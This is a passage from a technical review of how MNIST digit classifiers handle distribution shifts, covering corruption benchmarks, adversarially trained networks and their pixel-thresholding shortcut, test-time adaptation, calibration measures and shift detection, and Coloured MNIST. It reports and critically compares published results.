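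| Test images | Clean digits only | All but the tested corruption | All 31 | Tested corruption only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 56.33 | 87.39 | 96.88 | 99.07 |
| Canny edges | 67.17 | 73.98 | 95.72 | 99.11 |
| Fog | 91.68 | 96.57 | 96.38 | 99.29 |
| Zigzag | 91.79 | 96.13 | 97.92 | 99.05 |
| Brightness | 97.32 | 94.99 | 97.75 | 99.33 |
| Scale | 96.01 | 85.40 | 97.54 | 99.39 |
| Stripe | 91.47 | 75.36 | 98.21 | 99.28 |
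| Published mean, with clean digits | 91.21 | 92.58 | 97.60 | 99.15 |
| Mean of the 15 corruptions | 90.68 | 92.15 | 97.50 | 99.13 |

Training on the other 30 corruptions raised the mean over the 15 by only 1.47 points, and the mean over the 14 corruptions other than translation fell by 0.64 points. Nine corruptions improved and six got worse.

The size of the gain seems to depend on whether the other 30 include a similar shift. Shear, scaling, rotation and elastic distortion also move ink around, which probably explains the 31-point gain on translated digits. Fog resembles frost, snow, brightness and contrast, and training on those covered it so well that adding fog itself to the mixture made almost no difference (96.57% without it, 96.38% with it).

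The 16-point loss on stripe may come from full inversion, which was among the 30. A network that has learned to treat a white background as a sign of an inverted digit will struggle when only a strip down the middle is inverted. Training on negatives backfired similarly in some of the inversion experiments. The loss of nearly 11 points on scaled digits is harder to explain. Mu and Gilmer report a single figure for each combination, so the exact sizes of these drops are uncertain, but sampling error on 10,000 images is far too small to explain them.

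### What the score means after such training

A network trained only on clean digits can read foggy ones only if what it learned carries over to fog. Once the training set contains fog, the same test measures how well the network learned to read foggy digits from examples. In Mu and Gilmer's figures, training on all 31 corruptions instead of only clean digits raised the mean by 6.82 points, and 5.35 of those points came from including the tested corruption in the training set.

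The scores after direct training still indicate how accurate a network can be on the altered images. Their mean was 99.13%, so the images contain nearly everything a network needs. On Canny edges, the clean-trained network scored 67.17%, compared with 99.11% after direct training. Since the outlines alone were enough for the higher score, the lower one reflects what the clean-trained network had learned.

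Researchers who want to measure robustness to unforeseen shifts keep the test corruptions out of training. Zhang trained every model on clean MNIST only. *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025), which tests on small colour photographs, adds noise during training but leaves out the types of noise in its test sets. It also tests on a second collection of corruptions chosen to be unlike the usual ones. This is a sensible precaution because, as with fog, leaving the exact corruption out of training does little if similar ones stay in.

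Training on the expected shift is the right choice when the shift is known in advance and the aim is a working system. If a scanner will always deliver dark digits on white paper, the training set should include such images. *No Frames, Just Frequencies* (2026) applies this idea to smart glasses. A host computer adds the corruption expected in use to stored, labelled images, then trains the network on them, adjusting only the scale and offset in its normalisation layers. On some shifts the adapted network still did worse than the original, though less often at higher image resolutions. A fair test of such a system uses new images with the real shift rather than more synthetic ones, and checks that accuracy on clean images has not dropped.

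### Adversarially trained networks on MNIST-C

Adversarial training also alters the training images, but it chooses each alteration to suit the current network. For an image x with label y, the program searches a set S of allowed perturbations for the δ that most increases the training error L. It then adjusts the weights θ to reduce the error on the perturbed image:

minimise over θ the average of max L(θ, x + δ, y), with the maximum taken over δ in S.

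The usual search method, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes repeated small steps that raise the error and moves back into S whenever a step leaves it. On MNIST, S usually allows each pixel to change by up to ε = 0.3.

Mu and Gilmer tested five proposed defences on MNIST-C, and all five did worse on average than the simple CNN. Three were adversarially trained networks and one was a capsule network. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) introduced the fifth, ABS ("analysis by synthesis"), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*. ABS trains a separate image model for each digit and classifies the image as the digit whose model best accounts for it.

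| Network | Brightness | Fog | Impulse noise | Stripe | Mean of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple CNN, no defence | 97.32% | 91.68% | 95.20% | 91.47% | 90.68% |
| CNN A, trained with PGD | 44.64% | 65.21% | 57.47% | 62.54% | 78.84% |
| CNN B, trained with PGD | 10.36% | 50.08% | 55.72% | 80.20% | 77.55% |
| CNN B, trained with a generative network | 31.03% | 62.31% | 50.26% | 76.31% | 79.95% |
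| Capsule network | 19.67% | 16.31% | 85.45% | 30.30% | 76.14% |
| ABS | 98.08% | 52.14% | 97.10% | 24.39% | 81.36% |

The adversarially trained networks made more than twice as many errors as the simple CNN. On brightened digits, one of them was no better than guessing. But on Canny edges, they scored about 13 to 15 points higher than the simple CNN.

The table alone can't show that adversarial training caused the failures, because the three CNN designs differ and Mu and Gilmer did not test CNN A or CNN B after ordinary training. Researchers who looked inside adversarially trained networks provide better evidence.

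### The thresholding shortcut

As the Gaussian noise results suggested, a network can resist small changes to MNIST's nearly black-and-white pixels by turning values below about 0.5 black and values above it white. If an attacker can change each pixel by at most 0.3, black pixels stay at or below 0.3 and white ones at or above 0.7, so this restores the original digit. The network can therefore resist the attack without learning anything more about the shapes of digits.

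Adversarially trained networks have learned this thresholding trick without being programmed to use it. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) compares the first layer of an ordinary MNIST network with those of two adversarially trained ones that started from different random weights. Each adversarially trained network used only 3 of its 32 filters, and each of those three had a single non-zero weight. Such a filter computes ReLU(αx − β) for one pixel x, so its output stays at zero until x exceeds β/α.

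Brightening an image defeats these thresholding filters. If 0.6 is added to every pixel and the result is clipped at 1, the background becomes 0.6 and the ink stays at 1. An ordinary edge filter can still detect the difference of 0.4, but a hard cut at 0.5 turns the whole image white and erases the digit. The softer version, ReLU(x − 0.5), gives 0.1 for the background and 0.5 for the ink. This preserves the digit but leaves the background active everywhere, which did not occur in the later layers' training. Fog also brightens dark pixels. The white dots of impulse noise pass the threshold as easily as ink does, and a filter with one non-zero weight can't average them away.

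Schott and colleagues found that the leading adversarially trained network did little better than rounding each pixel to black or white. The network reached 88.79% accuracy against attacks limited to 0.3 per pixel. But when they instead limited the overall size of the perturbation or the number of altered pixels, it was as easy to fool as an undefended network. Raising the per-pixel limit to just 0.35 would have put a version of ABS with rounded pixels ahead.

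The thresholds are only part of the defence, since the later layers evidently need adversarial training too. The 2017 paper built the features it had described into a network by hand, without adversarial training, and PGD fooled that network on every test image. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) replaced the first layer with two fixed thresholds, ReLU(x − ε) and ReLU(x − (1 − ε)), and trained the remaining layers against attacks. That network became robust with far fewer training images than one without the fixed thresholds.

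Whether a network learns the shortcut also depends on the kind of attack used in training. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) found threshold filters in an MNIST network trained against attacks with a limit on the change to each pixel, but not in networks trained against attacks with a limit on the overall size of the change.

A low brightness score also does not prove that a network uses thresholds. The capsule network scored 19.67%, and its robustness was supposed to come from its design rather than from PGD training. Thresholding is a well-supported explanation for the PGD-trained networks, but whether it also explains the other networks' scores is still an open question.

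### The opposite result on CIFAR-10

Adversarial training usually helps on small colour photographs. *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* (2021) limited the overall size of the training perturbations and found better accuracy than ordinary training on every group of corruptions in CIFAR-10-C. These corruptions changed the images much more than the training perturbations did.

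Fog and reduced contrast are exceptions within those groups. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* gives accuracies at every severity, but only those for the mildest and strongest settings are shown here.

| Test images | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Gaussian noise, σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast, mildest | 94.73% | 86.65% | 90.51% |
| Contrast, strongest | 85.66% | 55.29% | 19.36% |
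| Fog, mildest | 94.90% | 86.75% | 91.53% |
| Fog, strongest | 76.58% | 44.17% | 38.01% |

Pixel values in photographs cover the whole range, so rounding them to black or white would throw away much of the picture. A network trained on CIFAR-10 has to resist attacks in some other way, which also seems to help against noise and blur.

This usual explanation for the difference between the datasets is probably right, but the two main results also differ in the limits used in training. The best-known MNIST defence limits the change to each pixel, while the 2021 CIFAR-10 work limits the overall change. Using MNIST-C to test a digit network trained with the overall limit would separate the two causes. If that network classified brightened digits well, the per-pixel limit would explain more of the difference than the dataset does.

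### Choosing features on the eight-domain suite

Cheng and Li took a different approach in 2026. They tried to keep only those internal features that cause correct answers in all four training domains. Their method has four steps:

1. Train an encoder that turns an image into several segments, each a short list of numbers, so that a generator can rebuild the image from them.
2. Train a classifier on all the segments.
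3. Score each segment by swapping parts of the list between images. If replacing one segment ruins the answer, that segment is necessary. If the answer survives when every other segment is replaced, it is sufficient.
4. Keep the two, three or four best segments and train a new classifier on those alone.

Step 3 scores each segment as −SF − NC, where NC is the share of images still classified correctly after the segment is replaced, and SF is the error rate when only that segment is kept. Each value comes from the training domain where it is worst. A segment with NC = 0.40 and SF = 0.30 scores −0.70, while a useless one, with NC near 0.98 and SF near 0.90, scores about −1.88.

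An optional third term, −λ(1 − M), works against this. M is the share of images whose answer stays the same after the swap, so the term rewards a segment whose replacement changes nothing, which is the opposite of necessity. With a classifier that is right about 98% of the time, M and NC are almost equal. At λ = 1 they would nearly cancel, leaving only sufficiency to determine the ranking. Cheng and Li don't give their value of λ.

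The next table shows the accuracies on the four unseen domains and the averages recalculated from them. IRM is invariant risk minimization, and CaSN(IRM) adds to it an earlier method of looking for necessary and sufficient features.

| Method | Rotate | Invert | Thick | Thin | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 92.75% | 9.79% | 90.67% | 38.41% | 57.91% |
| MLDG | 96.04% | 41.56% | 97.37% | 27.39% | 65.59% |
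| IRM | 97.24% | 38.25% | 97.38% | 55.71% | 72.15% |
| CaSN(IRM) | 97.13% | 39.25% | 96.43% | 58.99% | 72.95% |
| Cheng and Li, three segments | 95.52% | 85.43% | 94.73% | 75.83% | 87.88% |

The new method scores almost 15 points higher than CaSN(IRM) on average, and more than three-quarters of the net gain comes from inversion. Five of the six established alternatives to ERM did better than the new method on rotated digits, and four did better on thick digits. On this evidence, there is no reason to prefer it for tilted or bold handwriting.

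It's also unclear which part of the method produces the gain. Cheng and Li don't describe the network's architecture or say whether the ERM classifier used the same encoder. If it didn't, learning to rebuild images could account for some of the improvement. They don't report a test with randomly chosen segments, which would show how much the scoring contributes. ERM's poor result is a little suspicious, because it matched eight alternatives on DomainBed's rotated digits when every method received the same tuning.

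Cheng and Li also tested their method on PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, by training on two styles and testing on the other two. Their method averaged 91.39%, compared with 83.51% for ERM. MMD beat it on one of the six splits, by 92.58% to 91.38%, although Cheng and Li claim the best result on every split. IRM scored about 3 points below ERM on PACS, after beating it by 14 points on digits.

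### Adapting to unlabelled shifted images

Test-time adaptation adjusts a trained model using the shifted images it has to classify, without their labels. *Tent* (2020) describes the strict version, which uses only the trained network and the incoming images, without the training data.

The simplest method recalculates batch normalisation's stored mean μ and standard deviation σ on the shifted images. This can undo some shifts completely. For example, if dimming multiplies every pixel by c, a first-layer output w·x + k becomes c(w·x) + k. The output's distance from its new mean and its standard deviation are both multiplied by c, so the normalised output stays the same.

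Tent also adjusts the learned scale and offset in batch normalisation, γ and β, to make the network's answers more confident. It does this by minimising the entropy −Σ p log p, where p is the probability the network gives each digit. The entropy is 2.30 when all ten digits are equally likely and about 0.08 when one digit has a probability of 99%. On CIFAR-10-C, the error rate was 17.3% after recalculating the averages and 14.3% with Tent. The risk is that the network can be confident and wrong. For example, a network that answers "3" to every image with full confidence has an entropy of zero.

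*Domain Adaptation via Feature Refinement* (2025) uses more information than Tent. It trains one network on labelled clean digits while a second network learns from clean and unlabelled shifted digits to reproduce the first one's internal features. The shifted digits also update the first network's batch normalisation averages. The final classifier combines the second network's features with the first network's last layer. The paper calls this method training-time adaptation. Average accuracy on MNIST-C rose from 71.54% without adaptation to 97.41% with it.

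It lists error rates of 2.59% for the new method, 2.8% for the earlier adaptation method SHOT-IM, and 5.8% for recalculated averages (AdaBN). Some of the competing figures come from the much smaller LeNet-5, so the narrow lead over SHOT-IM is weak evidence that the new method is better.

Scores from these protocols answer different questions, because the network has seen different things beforehand.

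| Protocol | Shifted images seen before scoring | Labels for them | Accuracy on MNIST-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean training, simple CNN | None | None | 90.68% |
| Clean training, ResNet-18 | None | None | 71.54% |
| Training on the 30 other corruptions, simple CNN | Other corruptions | Yes | 92.15% |
| Adaptation, ResNet-18 | The tested corruption | No | 97.41% |
| Training on the tested corruption, simple CNN | The tested corruption | Yes | 99.13% |

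The adapted network's 97.41% should be compared with the scores of networks trained on the corruption, because it was adapted on the shifted images before it was scored. Comparing it with Zhang's clean-trained models, or with the simple CNN's 90.68%, would overstate its robustness.

Oprescu (2025), in *Unsupervised Few-Shot Sample Test-Time Adaptation via Entropy Minimization*, tested the stricter setting on digits dimmed to a fifth of their brightness. The networks had trained on only 100 images and scored 83.2% on clean digits and 67.4% on dimmed ones. Oprescu left the networks unchanged and multiplied each image by one number, chosen to minimise entropy, which raised accuracy on the dimmed digits to 83.3%. This number averaged 3.8, although 5 would have restored the pixels exactly. Recalculating the batch normalisation averages worked equally well, as expected from the algebra.

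With CoTTA, which is designed for a continuing stream of images, accuracy fell to 10.1%. Tent gained nothing, which is odd because it normally recalculates the averages too. It may have been run differently in the thesis.

The test favoured Oprescu's own method somewhat. Its single multiplier is exactly the right correction for dimming but would do nothing for a rotated digit. The images used for adaptation also came from the test set that Oprescu then scored, and picking an equal number of each digit requires the labels. The overlap hardly matters with ten images out of 10,000, but it matters more in small tests. *BoTTA* (2025) found on CIFAR-10-C that adapting and scoring on the same few images overestimates accuracy.

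Adaptation can also reduce accuracy, as CoTTA's collapse shows, so a result is hard to interpret without the unadapted network's accuracy. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) makes that comparison on CIFAR-10-C, running Tent and two other methods on the same batches as the unadapted network.

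## Detecting a shift from a model's outputs or inputs

People can adapt a network to shifted images only if they know the images have changed. In use, new images usually arrive without labels, so nobody can measure the drop in accuracy directly. Any sign of a shift has to come from the images themselves or from the probabilities the network assigns to the ten digits.

Classifying shifted digits correctly, giving low probabilities to wrong answers and detecting that the inputs have changed are separate abilities. For example, a program that only measures average brightness would detect nearly every inverted digit but couldn't classify any of them. Nasiri and Ghiasi-Shirazi's symmetric network produces the same outputs for a digit and its inverted version, so it classifies both equally well, but the inversion can't be detected from those outputs.

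### Calibration and AUROC

A network's confidence is the highest of its ten probabilities. The network is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be right. The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE), which is the average gap between accuracy and mean confidence across groups of answers with similar confidence, weighted by group size. The table shows the calculation for 100 invented digits before and after a shift.

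| | Clean | Shifted |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with 95% confidence | 80, of which 76 right | 60, of which 36 right |
| Answers with 70% confidence | 20, of which 10 right | 40, of which 16 right |
| Accuracy | 86% | 52% |
| Average confidence | 90% | 85% |
| ECE | 0.04 | 0.33 |

A useless program can have a perfect ECE. If it ignores the image and gives each digit its frequency in the test set, it always answers 1 with 11.35% confidence and is right 11.35% of the time. Its ECE is 0, and stays 0 under every label-preserving shift. The Brier score avoids this problem. It adds up the squared differences between the ten probabilities and the truth, which is 1 for the correct digit and 0 for the others. A certain and correct answer scores 0, a certain and wrong one scores 2, and the program that ignores the image averages about 0.90. (Some papers divide the score by the number of classes.)

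AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a score separates two groups. It is the chance that a random member of the group to be detected scores higher than a random member of the other group, with ties counting half. Suppose three clean digits have uncertainties of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and three shifted ones have 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6. The shifted digit scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

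An AUROC means little unless the paper specifies which two groups the score is meant to separate. If a network gives every noisy digit the same high uncertainty and every clean digit the same low uncertainty, its AUROC is 1 for separating noisy digits from clean ones, but 0.5 for separating wrong answers from right ones among the noisy digits. AUROC also depends only on the order of the scores, so a network that is 99% confident when right and 98% confident when wrong has an AUROC of 1 for detecting its errors, even if it makes many of them and is therefore badly calibrated.

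### Confidence on rotated and translated digits

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, trained LeNet networks on ordinary MNIST digits and tested them on digits rotated or moved sideways by increasing amounts. The movement was cyclic, so pixels that left one side of the image came back on the other. They compared seven ways of producing probabilities:

- **Ordinary network:** uses its probabilities unchanged.
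- **Temperature scaling:** divides the ten final scores by one number, chosen on spare clean digits, before converting them to probabilities. The answers stay the same.
- **Dropout:** switches off random units and averages the probabilities over 300 passes.
- **Ensemble:** averages ten networks trained from different random starting weights.
- **Stochastic variational inference (SVI):** learns a mean and a spread for every weight, then averages over 300 random draws of the weights.
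- **Last-layer dropout and last-layer SVI:** apply the same ideas near the output only.

As the shift grew, accuracy fell by similar amounts for all seven methods, but their Brier scores differed much more. SVI had the lowest accuracy on clean digits but by far the best Brier score under strong shifts. It was less confident overall, and its high-confidence answers were more often right.

Temperature scaling calibrated the network well on clean digits, but under shift only the ordinary network had a worse Brier score. This is expected, because a network that gets 99% of clean digits right needs an average confidence of about 99% to be calibrated on them, so a scaling factor chosen on clean digits can't lower its confidence much.

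SVI's lead was specific to MNIST. Ensembles did best on corrupted CIFAR-10 and ImageNet photographs, and Ovadia and colleagues found SVI hard to get working on ImageNet. On corrupted CIFAR-10, the upper quartile of ECE was 0.288 for the ordinary network, 0.187 for SVI, 0.180 for temperature scaling and 0.110 for the ensemble. An ensemble of five networks gave most of the benefit. Doubling the number of filters in a single network didn't help at medium and strong shifts, so the benefit doesn't seem to come from size alone.

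### Prediction sets

Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2020), in *Empirical Frequentist Coverage of Deep Learning Uncertainty Quantification Procedures*, reanalysed the same predictions using sets of digits. For each image, they added digits to a set, from most to least probable, until the probabilities totalled at least 95%. If a network gives 80% to 4, 12% to 9 and 5% to 7, the set is 4, 9 and 7. Coverage is the share of sets that contain the true digit, and width is the average number of digits in a set.

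| Method | Clean: coverage, width | Rotated: coverage, width | Translated: coverage, width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 99.7%, 1.03 | 47.2%, 1.75 | 48.0%, 1.80 |
| Temperature scaling | 99.9%, 1.06 | 52.4%, 2.27 | 53.8%, 2.35 |
| Dropout | 99.9%, 1.06 | 55.2%, 2.33 | 53.3%, 2.35 |
| Ensemble | 99.8%, 1.04 | 51.6%, 2.09 | 54.2%, 2.33 |
| SVI | 100.0%, 1.55 | 71.5%, 4.85 | 75.4%, 5.68 |

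The figures for shifted digits are averages over all strengths, with rotations from 15 to 180 degrees. No method comes near 95% coverage. SVI has the best coverage partly because its sets include about half of the ten digits. Random sets averaging 4.85 digits would cover 48.5% of the answers, 23 points less than SVI's sets on rotated digits. The ordinary network's sets beat random sets of the same size by about 30 points. SVI's advantage therefore comes mostly from its larger sets, which are still valuable if a person can check the uncertain cases.

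### Whether symmetry explains the recovery

At 15 degrees of rotation, all seven methods still had at least 95% coverage. Coverage then fell, but beyond about 120 degrees it rose again while the prediction sets became smaller. Kompa and colleagues think the likely reason is that some digits, such as 0 and 8, look the same upside down. They don't give results for each digit, which would test this.

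Symmetry could have a large effect, given the composition of the test set. The digits 0, 1 and 8, which look roughly the same after a half turn, make up 30.9% of it. Many handwritten 2s and 5s do too, and counting all 2s and 5s brings the share to 50.1%. Another 19.7% are 6s and 9s, which turn into each other, so a network should give confident wrong answers to many of them.

The turning point's position is a little harder to explain. A perfectly symmetric digit looks the same after a 120-degree turn as after a 60-degree turn the other way, so its coverage should start to recover at about 90 degrees. The overall minimum could still come later if digits such as 4 and 7 keep losing coverage beyond that angle. Wider sets can't be the cause, because the sets were shrinking.

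Symmetry is therefore a plausible explanation, but nobody seems to have confirmed it. If it is right, the recovery should come mainly from 0, 1 and 8, and to a lesser extent from 2 and 5. Ovadia and colleagues published their models' predictions, so this could be checked without any new training.

Translation also has a turning point, but for a simpler reason. The shift is cyclic and MNIST images are 28 pixels wide, so the largest possible shift is 14 pixels, and a shift of 20 pixels to the right is the same as one of 8 to the left. The width of SVI's sets had a correlation of 0.9 with the true distance, so the average width over a batch could give a rough warning of this shift.

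### Comparing two batches

Two-sample testing asks whether a batch of new images could plausibly come from the same distribution as a reference batch. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared many versions of it on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The best one overall has three steps:

1. Run both batches through an ordinary classifier and keep the ten probabilities for each image.
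2. For each of the ten classes, plot the share of images whose probability is below each possible value, and find the largest vertical gap between the two batches' curves. This is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test.
3. Report a shift if any of the ten gaps is significant at the 0.005 level. Dividing the usual 0.05 by ten keeps the risk of a false alarm at or below about 5% overall.

A gap must exceed about 0.24 to count as a shift when each batch has 100 images, but only about 0.024 when each has 10,000. The next table gives the share of runs in which the test reported a shift. Each figure combines results from MNIST and CIFAR-10, so none is for digits alone.

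| Shift | 100 new images | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation 1 | 3% | 10% | 10% |
| Gaussian noise, 10 | 13% | 23% | 37% |
| Gaussian noise, 100 | 63% | 87% | 100% |
| Small rotation, translation and zoom | 30% | 70% | 93% |
| Medium rotation, translation and zoom | 67% | 90% | 100% |
| Large rotation, translation and zoom | 70% | 97% | 100% |
| Some images of class 0 removed | 7% | 40% | 70% |

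The noise settings imply that pixel values run from 0 to 255, so on a scale from 0 to 1 they are about 0.004, 0.04 and 0.39. The test detected the weakest noise only 10% of the time, not far above the false-alarm rate. These misses matter little because noise that weak should barely affect a digit classifier.

Rabanser and colleagues also varied the share of images they altered in a batch. With 1,000 new images, the test detected a shift in 54% of runs when a tenth of them were altered, 72% when half were and 84% when all were. With 100 new images, the figures were 25%, 53% and 64%.

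The 25% average overstates how well the test detects most of the shifts, because it includes two combined shifts in which part of the change was the same at every setting. In one of them, every image belonged to class 0. The test detected these two in at least 93% of runs with 100 images. If it did about as well on them at the 10% setting, its detection rate for the other shifts must average under 10%, close to the false-alarm rate. Such a low rate makes sense because altering a tenth of a batch can't be expected to produce a gap larger than 0.1.

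With 1,000 images, the test detected 70% of all shifts using the classifier's ten probabilities, 46% using only its predicted labels, and 54% using raw pixels. Using raw pixels requires 784 separate comparisons, so the threshold for each must be stricter.

A detected shift may be harmless. The method detected a difference between MNIST's own training and test sets, apparently because the 6s lean slightly further to the right in the training set. To check whether a shift matters, Rabanser and colleagues trained a second network to tell new images from reference ones, had the most distinctive new images labelled, and measured the original classifier's accuracy on those. This requires far fewer labels than labelling the whole batch. By this check, the difference between the two MNIST sets is harmless.

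### Detecting single thick digits

A two-sample test applies to a batch as a whole and doesn't identify which images are unusual. Castro and colleagues tested detection one image at a time. They combined plain, thinned and thickened digits, trained only on those with an estimated stroke thickness below 3 pixels, and tested whether two kinds of score could separate the thicker ones from the rest.

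The first score came from a LeNet-5 classifier with dropout and measured how much its predictions varied from pass to pass. It is the entropy of the averaged probabilities minus the average entropy of the separate passes. If half of the passes give a 4 100% probability and the other half give a 9 100%, the score is 0.69. If every pass gives both digits 50%, as it might for an ambiguous image, the score is 0 because the passes do not differ. The AUROC for detecting thick digits was 0.67. Uncertainty rose clearly for strokes above about 5 pixels but did not jump at 3.

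The second score was the reconstruction error of an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image to ten numbers and tries to rebuild it. This score had an AUROC of 0.85. The rebuilt thick digits had thinner strokes than the originals, which suggests that the network made them more like its training data.

If the scores in each group were normally distributed with equal spread, a threshold with a 5% false alarm rate would catch about 43% of the thick digits at an AUROC of 0.85, and about 15% at 0.67. Neither detection rate is high enough to flag single images reliably. Detection is hard partly because the limit is sharp, so a digit with 3.1-pixel strokes counts as an outlier but looks almost the same as one with 2.9-pixel strokes.

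The autoencoder may have done better for at least two reasons. Stroke thickness is little help in identifying a digit, so a classifier may learn to ignore it, while an autoencoder has to reproduce it. Thick digits also contain more ink, which may increase reconstruction error regardless of the training data. Training on thick digits and trying to detect thin ones would help distinguish between these explanations.

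### Detecting noise without reading the digits

Caprio, Manchingal and Cuzzolin (2025), in *Credal and Interval Deep Evidential Classifications*, report a clear case of good detection with poor accuracy. Their method, CDEC, combines three small fully connected networks. Each one estimates a "virtual count" for every digit, a measure of how many training examples of that digit lie near the new image in the network's internal description. If nⱼ is the count for digit j, its probability is

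(1 + nⱼ) / (10 + the sum of all ten counts).

An image unlike anything in the training set has counts near zero, so every digit gets a probability of about 10%.

On clean digits, CDEC was 98.11% accurate, compared with 97.50% for a Bayesian method using networks of similar size. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.2, CDEC's accuracy fell to 47.92%, while the Bayesian method's fell only to 90.30%. CDEC's uncertainty scores still separated noisy images from clean ones well. A possible reason, based on the formula, is that noise moves images away from all the training examples, which makes the probabilities nearly equal. Nearly equal probabilities make the noise easy to detect but leave little basis for choosing a digit. Caprio and colleagues do not test this explanation.

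CDEC's scores were also good at ranking errors on clean digits, with an AUROC of 0.947 against 0.868 for the Bayesian method. The choice of score can matter even when the answers are identical. Two versions of a related single-network method gave the same answers, but because they calculated uncertainty from probability ranges of different widths, one had an AUROC for errors of 0.945 and the other had 0.437, which is worse than guessing.

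### Harmful and harmless shifts

Kozyra and Reinert (2026), in *TASTE*, designed a score to respond mainly to shifts that affect a particular network's output. For an image x, it is

Δf(x) + ∇log p(x) · ∇f(x).

Here f is the probability of the predicted digit, and ∇f describes how that probability changes with each pixel. A separate network estimates ∇log p, which points towards images more typical of the training data, and Δf is the sum of the second derivatives of f. Under suitable conditions, the score averages zero over the training distribution.

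A large shift can leave the average score unchanged. Suppose the training inputs x₁ and x₂ are independent standard normal variables and f = x₂ − x₁. Then ∇log p = (−x₁, −x₂), ∇f = (−1, 1) and Δf = 0, so the score is x₁ − x₂. Adding 7 to both inputs moves the data far from the training set but changes neither f nor the score, whose average stays at 0. Adding 7 to x₁ and subtracting 7 from x₂ raises the average score to 14.

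On MNIST, the average score stayed near zero when Kozyra and Reinert moved the digits, but rose sharply when they rotated the digits by up to 90 degrees. Moving the digits did not affect accuracy, while rotating them reduced it. Scores based only on how likely an image was under the training distribution did not distinguish moved digits from rotated ones.

Translation can still lower accuracy in other settings. It was the hardest corruption for Mu and Gilmer's simple CNN, and accuracy also fell in the 2019 LeNet tests. Kozyra and Reinert placed each digit in a 64 by 64 image, which left room to move it without cutting it off. Their CNN also averaged each filter's responses over the whole image before classifying, which discards most positional information. LeNet has separate final weights for different positions, and the cyclic shifts could split a digit across two edges.

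The fully connected networks that Caprio and colleagues used should be even more sensitive. They have a separate weight for every pixel, so moving a three-pixel-wide stroke three pixels sideways puts it entirely on weights trained for other parts of the image. If the 2026 score works as intended, it should rise when these networks receive translated digits. Testing the same translations on both kinds of network would check this.

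Standard detection benchmarks may undervalue a score of this kind because they expect it to detect every altered image, even when the alteration is harmless. On corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs, the score had an AUROC of 0.619 for single images, compared with 0.540 to 0.626 for nine other methods. Its AUROC was 0.681 for impulse noise but 0.537 for brightness changes, little better than guessing. The low figure for brightness is a failure if the aim is to detect any change, but it may be correct behaviour if the network still classifies the brighter images well.

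## Whether digit results predict behaviour on realistic shifts

An MNIST image has one centred digit on a plain background, and most digit tests alter it in only one way. A program that reads scanned forms has to find each digit among printed lines and other digits, on a page that may be faint, tilted and creased all at once. The usual digit tests also leave out variation in background, colour and lighting, some of which may correlate with particular labels.

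Testing combinations of alterations soon becomes unwieldy. Six alterations at five severities each make 30 test sets when applied singly and 375 when applied in pairs, and accuracy on a pair doesn't follow from accuracy on each alteration alone.

Friedman and Chowers (2024), in *Control+Shift*, describe a trade-off between control and realism. Datasets with a known, adjustable shift tend to look artificial, while in realistic ones it is hard to tell how large the shift is. They tried to get both by using an image generator, which turns a list of random numbers into a picture. In one test, they trained classifiers on pictures from one half of a sphere of possible inputs, then tested them on pictures from a half tilted by some angle. At 45 degrees, a quarter of the test region is new. The pictures look almost the same at every angle, yet accuracy fell as the shift grew, and it still dropped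 by around 10 points with data augmentation. Networks can evidently fail on changes that blur and rotation tests would not reveal, although some of the failures may be caused by traces the generator leaves in the pictures.

Digit results could support three claims about a network in use: that it has a particular fault, that it will do better than another network, or that it will reach a certain accuracy. A fault is the easiest to establish. A network that classifies only 10% of inverted digits correctly will fail if a scanner produces dark digits on a white background, whatever else is different about the scans. Low scores on brightened digits likewise helped to expose the thresholding shortcut in adversarially trained networks. Ranking networks requires their order on altered digits to stay the same on realistic images, and forecasting accuracy also requires the size of the accuracy loss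 to stay the same.

### A colour cue that reverses

Coloured MNIST tests whether a network relies on a misleading link between a digit's colour, red or green, and its label. As in Rotated-Colored MNIST, the network only sorts digits into 0 to 4 and 5 to 9, and some labels are randomly flipped, which limits a classifier that uses shape alone to about 75% accuracy. Colour matches the recorded label in 90% of images in one domain, 80% in another and 10% in a third.

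Inversion changes every digit in the same way whatever its label, so it gives no clue to the digit's class. In Coloured MNIST, colour does give a clue, and in the two training domains it is more reliable than shape. Colour alone predicts 90% of the labels in one domain and 80% in the other, or 85% overall, while shape predicts 75%. Ordinary training therefore favours colour. In the third domain the link between colour and label reverses, and a network that uses only colour is right 10% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

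Measured scores match this arithmetic. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim (2026), in *Abduction—Deduction Entanglement*, report 10.0% for ERM on the reversed domain and between 9.8% and 10.5% for 13 other training methods. All of these networks were chosen for their accuracy on the training domains, which worsens the results because networks that use colour score higher on those domains.

When the 90% domain is unseen, ERM scores 71.7%, probably with little help from colour. The two training domains are then the 80% one and the reversed one, and colour matches the label in about 45% of their combined images. Colour is therefore nearly useless, and the network has to learn shape. With the same digits and training method, a network can learn either colour or shape, depending on the training domains.

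Jalaldoust and Bareinboim's own method scored 76.0% on the reversed domain, about the highest score possible from shape alone. After ordinary training, the method repeatedly searches for a plausible new domain on which the network's final layer does badly, then retrains that layer to do better there. The search changes the internal features that may carry misleading clues and keeps the relation between the other features and the label fixed.

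The method led ERM by 66 points on digits, but on the photographs and artwork of PACS it averaged 84.6%, slightly below ERM's 85.5%. Invariant risk minimization also lost its lead over ERM on PACS in Cheng and Li's experiments. Coloured MNIST is good for revealing that a network has taken a shortcut, but these results give no reason to use it to choose a training method for pictures without such a strong, reversible clue.

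### From MNIST to postal digits and house numbers

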